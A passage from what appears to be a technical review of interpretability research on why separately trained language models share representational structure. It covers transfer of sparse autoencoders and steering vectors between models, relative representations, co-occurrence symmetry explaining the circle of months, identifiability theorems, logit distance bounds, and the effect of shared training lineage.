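The maps can also transfer an SAE from one model to the other. To apply the small model's SAE to the large model, a researcher maps the large model's activation into the small model's space, runs the SAE and maps the result back. The transferred SAE was better than a random one but worse than one trained on the large model. On Pythia, further training of the transferred SAE reached about 90% explained variance with 30–50% less computation than training from a random start.

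To find out which features transfer well, Chen and colleagues multiplied each latent's strength by its direct effect on the score of the actual next token, and correlated these products between the two models. They also had a language model rewrite sentences, keeping the structure but changing the meaning, so that "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" became "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". They classed latents that fired on all versions as structural and the rest as semantic. In GPT-2, structural latents transferred fairly consistently, while semantic ones tended to transfer either very well or badly. The larger model may use its extra dimensions for more specific meanings.

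The correlation combines activations with an approximate causal role, but the transferred latents get their input from the large model through the fitted map, so a poor score may reflect a poor map. One latent's causal role was tested directly. In GPT-2 Small, this latent makes a particular head attend more to the first token, which effectively switches that head off. After transfer to GPT-2 Medium, it had the same effect on one head but the opposite effect on another, so its role was only partly the same.

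### Comparing relations instead of coordinates

Relative representations allow researchers to compare models without fitting a map between them. The researcher picks a set of reference texts, called anchors, which both models must process, and describes every other text by its cosine similarity to each anchor. If the anchors are about football, cooking and law, a text about a court case might become (0.1, 0.2, 0.8) in both models, even if their activations have different numbers of dimensions.

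The method vec2vec learns to translate between two systems that turn whole texts into vectors. It trains on a separate collection of vectors from each system, and the two collections need not come from the same texts. Training pushes translated vectors to be hard to distinguish from the target system's own, to return to their starting points when translated back, and to keep the same similarities to one another. Successful translation is strong evidence of shared geometry, because the training data does not show which vectors belong together. But vec2vec compares final text embeddings, so it does not establish that two language models use the same features internally.

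Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, compare how context moves a word's activation. They put about 1,000 words into a neutral prompt, "Thinking of the following concept", and into five others that ask about, for example, sensory properties or typical situations. A word's shift is the difference between its activation in one of these five prompts and in the neutral one.

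To test whether two models share these shifts, they set aside a fifth of the words and predicted their shifts in the second model from relations in the first. Suppose the shift of "lemon" in Qwen has a cosine of 0.8 with the shift of "orange" and 0.2 with that of "hammer". If the shifts of "orange" and "hammer" in Llama are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the prediction for "lemon" in Llama is

(0.8 × (1, 0) + 0.2 × (0, 1)) / (0.8 + 0.2) = (0.8, 0.2)

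Hu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B to make such predictions for Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The predictions were better than chance for both the size and direction of a shift, even after the researchers subtracted the average shift that all words share. When they shuffled the weights taken from Qwen, the scores fell to about zero, so the match depends on the relations between particular words.

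Across 16 models, those with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, tended to agree more with Qwen2.5-32B on these shifts. Agreement had a correlation of 0.78 with MMLU score and 0.31 with model size. However, five of the 16 are smaller Qwen2.5 models, and three others are Ministral models, which Mistral made by pruning a larger model and training the pruned version to imitate the original. The 16 results are therefore not independent, and family membership could explain part of the trend.

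Hu and colleagues show that geometry matches across model families, both for words and for the way context shifts them. They don't match individual features or test whether the models use the shifts.

### Carrying a steering vector to another model

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. If a vector from one model has the same effect in another, this is evidence that it plays the same causal role in both.

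Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, first compared the token vectors of models within a family. They computed the cosines between the vectors of 20,000 tokens in each model, then correlated these cosines across models. The correlations were high for GPT-2 and Llama 3 but low for Gemma 2. In the larger Llama models, which have separate embedding and unembedding tables, only the unembeddings matched well.

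They then transferred steering vectors in three steps:

1. Take the unembeddings of 100,000 tokens in both models and fit a matrix A that maps the source model's vectors to the target's.
2. Multiply the source model's steering vector by A.
3. Add the result, suitably scaled, to the residual stream of the target model.

Vectors from the 1B and 3B Llama 3 models usually changed the 8B model's answers in much the same way as its own vectors did, for example on questions that test for sycophancy. Within the GPT-2 family, vectors taken from another model reduced toxic text about as well as the model's own vectors in most cases.

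A map fitted to output vectors also works in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues' work suggests a possible reason, since they propose that a vector added to the residual stream can survive to the last layer and directly raise the scores of certain tokens there. The vectors closest to the GPT-2 toxicity direction, for example, include those for swear words. The transfer may therefore show only that the two directions promote the same tokens, not that the middle layers process them in the same way.

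Chen and colleagues used their stitching maps to transfer vectors between two Gemma models, where each vector makes the model answer in another language. The transferred vectors worked better for more common languages and failed for some languages. Both Gemma models learned partly by imitating a larger model, so the successes are not evidence that separately trained models develop the same direction.

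Tests across model families have had mixed results. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) translated concept directions from Gemma to Llama with a Procrustes map. Averaged over layers, steering Llama with the translated directions scored 5.6 points lower than steering it with its own vectors. An ordinary linear regression, which can stretch the space as well as rotate it, gave weaker and less consistent results.

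*Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) found a much larger gap between families. On one behavioural test, steering transferred from a 1B Llama model succeeded in 89% and 84% of cases on two larger Llama models but in only 20% and 29% on two Qwen models. A simpler method, which pairs layers at the same relative depth, reached 52% on the smaller Qwen model but only 2–3% on the other three. A failed transfer can therefore result from a poor choice of layers, even if the target model has a suitable direction.

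*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) also explains that a probe, which detects a concept, and a steering vector, which changes it, need different rules for conversion between models. Suppose that model B has the same activations as model A except that its first coordinate is twice as large. The steering vector (1, 1) in A becomes (2, 1) in B, because a change to the first coordinate must also be twice as large. The probe (1, 1) becomes (0.5, 1), because halving its first weight offsets the doubled coordinate and keeps the score the same. The two directions were identical in A but have a cosine of 0.8 in B. They stay identical only if the map between the models is a pure rotation or reflection.

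The most useful controls test whether the map itself contributes to the transfer. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) fits a Procrustes map between the Jacobian-lens vectors of two models, using only some of the words they share. It then steers with words left out of the fit, excluding any that share a stem with a word used to fit the map. The controls include a random direction and a map fitted to shuffled word pairs. If the shuffled map worked equally well, the transfer would not depend on any correspondence between the models.

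A direction transferred from one model can steer another even when it aligns poorly with the second model's own direction. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) transferred directions for six emotions between models that process both images and text, using maps fitted to images of neutral faces without the emotion directions or their labels. After mapping, directions derived from images had cosine similarities of 0.64 to 0.72 with the target model's own directions. Directions derived from text reached only 0.18 to 0.29, yet both adding and subtracting them selectively changed the intended emotion.

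A cosine of 0.18 is far above chance in a space with thousands of dimensions, but most of the transferred vector is still orthogonal to the target model's own direction. The small component along that direction could be enough to produce the effect, or the target model might respond in the same way to several different directions. A researcher could test this by removing that component and steering with the rest. If the effect disappeared, the removed component would be responsible.

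## Why different models develop similar structure

Separately trained models place the same texts near each other more often than chance would predict, and some directions work in more than one model. These similarities have at least four possible causes, each with a testable prediction, and several could operate at once.

| Possible cause | How it would make models alike | Result that would count against it |
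|---|---|---|
| Language statistics | Models absorb the same regularities in which words appear together | Models share a structure that word co-occurrence cannot supply |
| Training objective | Equal predictions force equivalent representations | Models make nearly the same predictions with very different representations |
| Architecture | The design of the network imposes the structure before any learning | Untrained networks lack the structure, or very different designs also learn it |
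| Common lineage | Models inherit structure from shared documents, tokenisers or parent models | Models with no shared data or ancestors agree just as closely |

### Co-occurrence and the circle of months

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* proves that word embeddings arrange the months in a circle if how often two months appear together, relative to how common each word is, depends only on their distance around the year. Under this symmetry, January and March appear together as often, in relative terms, as June and August, because both pairs are two months apart.

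The four seasons make a smaller example. It uses M, the measure of excess co-occurrence that Nava and Wyart used to explain concept hierarchies. Suppose M is 0.8 for a season with itself, 0.4 for neighbouring seasons and 0.2 for opposite ones:

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Spring | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Summer | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
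| Autumn | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Each row is the row above it, shifted by one place. Any matrix with this pattern has waves as its eigenvectors, whatever numbers it contains. In this case they are

- (1, 1, 1, 1), with eigenvalue 1.8
- (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), both with eigenvalue 0.6
- (1, −1, 1, −1), with eigenvalue 0.2

Models such as word2vec take a word's coordinates from these eigenvectors, each scaled to length 1 and then multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue. The two eigenvectors with eigenvalue 0.6 put winter at (0.55, 0), spring at (0, 0.55), summer at (−0.55, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.55), evenly spaced on a circle. The last eigenvector raises winter and summer by 0.22 and lowers spring and autumn by the same amount, so the loop bends up and down. Modell and colleagues saw a similar bend in Mistral's weekday loop.

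If co-occurrence falls off exponentially with distance, as it roughly does for months and years, the slowest waves have the largest eigenvalues. For months, the first two principal components therefore show a circle, and the ripples appear only in later components. Historical years don't wrap around, so they form an open curve. A linear probe can still recover the year from this curve, because a weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line. The squared error of the best probe on r components falls roughly as 1/r for a timeline and 1/√r for a map.

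The predicted curves closely match both Wikipedia word embeddings and the activations of large language models. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because PCA produces waves from almost anything that changes smoothly. An experiment that removed data is more informative. The researchers built a co-occurrence matrix for 25,000 words from Wikipedia, deleted every entry for a pair of months and computed embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the right order. (The plot leaves out "May", which has other meanings.)

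The circle of months survives deleting the month pairs because many other words also depend on the time of year. "Ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite. This seasonal pattern strengthens with the number of seasonal words, while the deletion changes only 12 × 12 = 144 entries. Embeddings with far fewer dimensions than words keep the strongest patterns in the whole vocabulary, so they recover the circle. A handful of highly seasonal words restored the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not.

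This helps explain why a circle could appear in models with different training data. The data doesn't have to contain any particular set of sentences, as long as the writers mention seasonal things at the right time of year.

The proofs cover only embeddings with one fixed vector per word. In a language model, the arrangement of the months became more circular from layer to layer when the prompt made clear that "May" was a month, and the theory does not yet explain how context does this. Co-occurrence also can't account for some structures that networks learn, such as the map of cities in Prieto and colleagues' network or Claude's curve for character counts. But those two results come from individual networks, so they don't show that separately trained models share such structures.

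### What identical predictions guarantee

The training objective could also make models alike. An invertible linear change to a model's final-layer activations doesn't affect its predictions if the unembeddings change to match. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) proved in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* that, under certain conditions, the final-layer activations of two models with identical next-token probabilities can differ only by such a change.

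The proof compares pairs of tokens. For tokens a and b with unembeddings u(a) and u(b), and a final activation x,

log(P(a) / P(b)) = (u(a) − u(b)) · x

because the denominator of the softmax cancels out. Two models with the same probabilities must have the same log ratios for every text. In n dimensions, n of these ratios determine x completely, provided that the differences between unembeddings point in n independent directions.

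Suppose the differences between the output vectors for two pairs of tokens are (1, 0) and (0, 1) in model A, and (1, 1) and (0, 2) in model B. If both models give these pairs log probability ratios of 2 and 1 for a text, its activation must be (2, 1) in A and (1.5, 0.5) in B. For any text, an activation of (r, s) in A corresponds to (r − s/2, s/2) in B, so a single linear map converts every activation.

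The theorem requires the same vocabulary, the same number of dimensions and at least n + 1 sufficiently varied tokens. Language models usually have enough tokens, but no two separately trained models give identical probabilities. The theorem also covers only the activation just before the unembedding, while much of the evidence for shared structure comes from middle layers.

Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences and found that the final layers were more strongly correlated across models than three earlier layers were. This fits the theorem but doesn't really test it, because the models have different widths and make different predictions. They also belong to one family, which could make them similar for other reasons. In an experiment on images, linear similarity between networks increased with training data and network size.

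### When predictions are only close

Training on text reduces the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the distribution of the text and the model's predictions. For two distributions p and q, it is

KL = sum over tokens of p × log(p / q)

KL divergence weights each token's term by its probability under one of the two models being compared, so tokens that model considers very unlikely hardly count. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) showed that the KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map brings their representations close together.

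In *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) studied a measure that does give a guarantee. To compute the logit distance d between two models, they shift each model's token scores, or logits, to have a mean of zero, average the squared distance between the two lists of scores over texts, and take the square root.

Suppose two models share a vocabulary of three tokens. One gives the tokens probabilities of 0.899999, 0.1 and 0.000001, and the other gives them 0.899, 0.1 and 0.001. The KL divergence is only 0.001, but the logit distance is 5.6, almost entirely because of the third token. That token's logit constrains the activation as much as any other logit does, so two models can make nearly the same predictions with very different geometry.

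If d is small, the final activations must be nearly linear transformations of each other. Nielsen and colleagues prove that

mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d² / (m × μ)

where m is the number of dimensions and μ is the variance of the scores along the direction in which they vary least, among the m that the model can use. The correlation is 1 if a linear map relates the two spaces exactly. With m = 50, μ = 0.1 and d² = 0.5, it must be at least 0.9. With μ = 0.001, the bound is −9 and guarantees nothing. Real activations barely vary in some directions, so even a small logit distance may guarantee little for a large language model.

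A small KL divergence does limit the logit distance if every token has a probability of at least τ, but the limit is very loose:

d² ≤ 4 × (log τ)² / τ × KL

With 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 0.00002. A KL divergence of 0.001 then guarantees only that d² is below about 23,000.

Nielsen and colleagues also tested this on distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's outputs. One teacher learned to recognise 33 bird classes and 33 visual attributes, such as crest colour. Its students were trained only on its class predictions.

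| Model | Class accuracy | Attribute accuracy with a linear probe | Correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% | |
| Student trained to reduce KL divergence | 93% | 6% | 0.42 |
| Student trained to match the scores | 92% | 75% | 0.99 |

Guessing would give 3% on the attributes, so the first student learned the classes as well as the teacher but lost nearly all of the linear information about attributes. The comparison is not entirely fair because the student that matched the scores also ended up with the smaller KL divergence, so part of the gap could come from less successful training. Even so, a network can make accurate predictions without copying another network's space.

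These experiments used small image models. If the result holds for language models, the objective alone cannot explain why their representations are linearly similar, and something about the training process may be responsible. Nielsen and colleagues also suggest that close predictions may guarantee another kind of similarity, and point to the agreement on nearest neighbours found in tests of the Platonic hypothesis.

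### Agreement in predictions and in activations

Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, compares models by their predictions, which do not depend on a choice of coordinates. If p and q are a model's next-token probabilities after two texts, the Fisher–Rao distance between the texts is

distance = 2 × arccos(sum over tokens of √(p × q))

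With two possible tokens, predictions of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) give a sum of 0.8 and a distance of 1.29. Identical predictions have a distance of 0, and predictions with no token in common have a distance of π. Picozzi computed the distances between all pairs of 200 sentence openings from Wikipedia in each model, then correlated the models' rankings of these distances. The models don't need to share a tokeniser, because each distance compares two predictions from the same model.

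The comparison covered ten models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, including transformers, recurrent networks and state-space models, a newer design that also reads text in sequence. The average rank correlation was 0.88. For distances between activations, the correlation was 0.62 in the middle layers and 0.61 in the last.

The 0.88 agreement is unlikely to have a superficial explanation. At least 98% of it remained after Picozzi controlled for either similar spelling or the predictions of a simple model based on short word sequences. To remove the effect of tokenisers, he converted each prediction into probabilities for the next byte of text. Models with different tokenisers then had an agreement of 0.91.

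But two models that predict the same language well must share much of this geometry. Two models with identical predictions would score 1 even if their activations had no obvious similarity. The score of 0.88 is therefore evidence that models learn to make similar predictions, and only the lower figures are evidence about their latent spaces. Those figures are based on cosine distance, which a few large coordinates can dominate, so they may understate the similarity.

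Picozzi also compared the directions that most affect each model's predictions by how they change word probabilities. A null baseline that kept the size of each word's change but randomised the directions accounted for about 89% of the overlap between model families in the leading directions. He concludes that models share little beyond the distributions themselves.

His results on learning order give some support to the statistical account. Before looking at how particular Pythia models learned a set of facts, he measured how strongly sequences of one to three words in the training text favoured the right answer over an alternative. With a formula fitted to other facts, these measurements explained 78–79% of the variance in the models' preferences during training. In an artificial language, facts that required longer sequences took about 4.3 times as many training steps to learn as otherwise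 identical facts. If models learn simple statistics first, the geometry of word pairs may be an early structure that many of them share.

### What architecture contributes

Two networks can place the same texts close together before any training. Suppose each network gives every word a random vector, unrelated to the other network's vector for that word, and represents a text by the average of its word vectors. Random vectors are nearly perpendicular, so two texts that share two of their three words, such as "the cat sat" and "the cat slept", have a cosine of about 2/3 in both networks. Both texts have a cosine near 0 with "a dog barked".

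A comparison of real untrained transformers would show how much of the reported similarity, including Wolfram and Schein's diagonal, needs no training.

Picozzi tested the effect of architecture by training transformers and two kinds of recurrent network on eight pairs of artificial languages. The languages in each pair had the same word frequencies and were equally predictable, but differed in which words followed each context. Changing the language reproduced more than 99% of the intended difference in output geometry, while changing the architecture had almost no effect.

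This rules out a strong version of the architectural account for predictions but not for activations, because the experiment measured only outputs and required all models to predict accurately. Accurate models of the same language could hardly have had different output geometries. Fu and colleagues' comparison of number embeddings in an LSTM and a transformer trained on the same text shows that internal structure can depend on architecture.

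### Common lineage and dependent samples

*Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) lists five model families trained on parts of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages: GPT, Jamba, Llama, PaLM and Phi. GPT, Llama and PaLM also share Wikipedia and collections of books. Two of these models could have similar activations partly because they were trained on the same documents.

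To test this, the researchers split a text corpus into 80 blocks and varied how many blocks two small GPT-style models shared in training. CKA rose with the overlap, both on text like their training data and on Wikipedia. The models in each pair had the same architecture, so differences in width cannot explain the trend. Even pairs with no shared blocks trained on the same kind of text, so the increase reflects the added effect of training on the same documents.

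Another experiment trained pairs of image models on the same pictures of digits and shapes but varied their tasks. One model might learn to name the digit and the other the shape. The models were more similar when their tasks shared more attributes, which supports the idea that the training objective matters. But on two sets of photographs, models with more categories in common had lower CKA on images of the kind they had trained on. All the models were small, so the size of these effects in current language models is unknown.

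Models can be related in other ways too:

- A shared tokeniser divides text into the same units, which gives two models the same opportunities for superficial matches.
- Distillation passes on a teacher's mistakes and preferences along with what it knows about language. The bird experiment suggests that the student's predictions may inherit more than its latent space does.
- Models fine-tuned from one base model start with the same weights and coordinates, so similar directions may simply have survived the fine-tuning.

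These relationships mean that ten models do not provide ten independent observations. If the results from n models all have a correlation of ρ with one another, their average is as reliable as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent results. For ten models and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.8. Comparing every pair gives 45 scores but adds no new models. The same caution applies to the definitions about clergy that recurred across models in the semantic void experiments.

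A stricter study would treat each model family as one observation, or at least report agreement within and between families separately. Picozzi found that lineage affects the part of the output geometry that his models do not all share. He compared models from seven training pipelines, but different pipelines can still use the same web pages.

### The world, the text or the training

Similarity in how different models represent the seasons is evidence about both text and the world, because people write about skiing when there is snow. We can separate the two where writing distorts its subject. For example, GPT-2 represents recent years as further apart than early ones, although time passes at the same rate. If other models share this spacing, it would be better evidence of how people write about the past than of a common model of time.

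Comparisons with vision models provide the best evidence that something beyond text is involved. Picozzi compared two language models' activations for a set of concepts with those of DINOv2, a vision model trained without text, averaging DINOv2's activations over photographs of each concept. The rank correlation was 0.39, and 84% of the association remained after controlling for how often the words occur together. Shared documents and tokenisers cannot easily explain this result. But people decided what to photograph and how to categorise the photographs, so the shared structure may reflect the world as people record it.

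Training practice is the more likely explanation when models agree mostly within a family, as with the steering vectors that worked in other Llama models but mostly failed in Qwen. To separate its effect from that of the text, researchers could train a model from scratch on Australian writing, in which "ski" should appear more often with "July" than with "January". If text statistics determine the layout, the months should still form a circle, but "ski" should move to the other side of it. A model fine-tuned on the same writing from a parent trained mostly on northern-hemisphere text might leave "ski" near January, which would suggest that it inherited the position from its parent.
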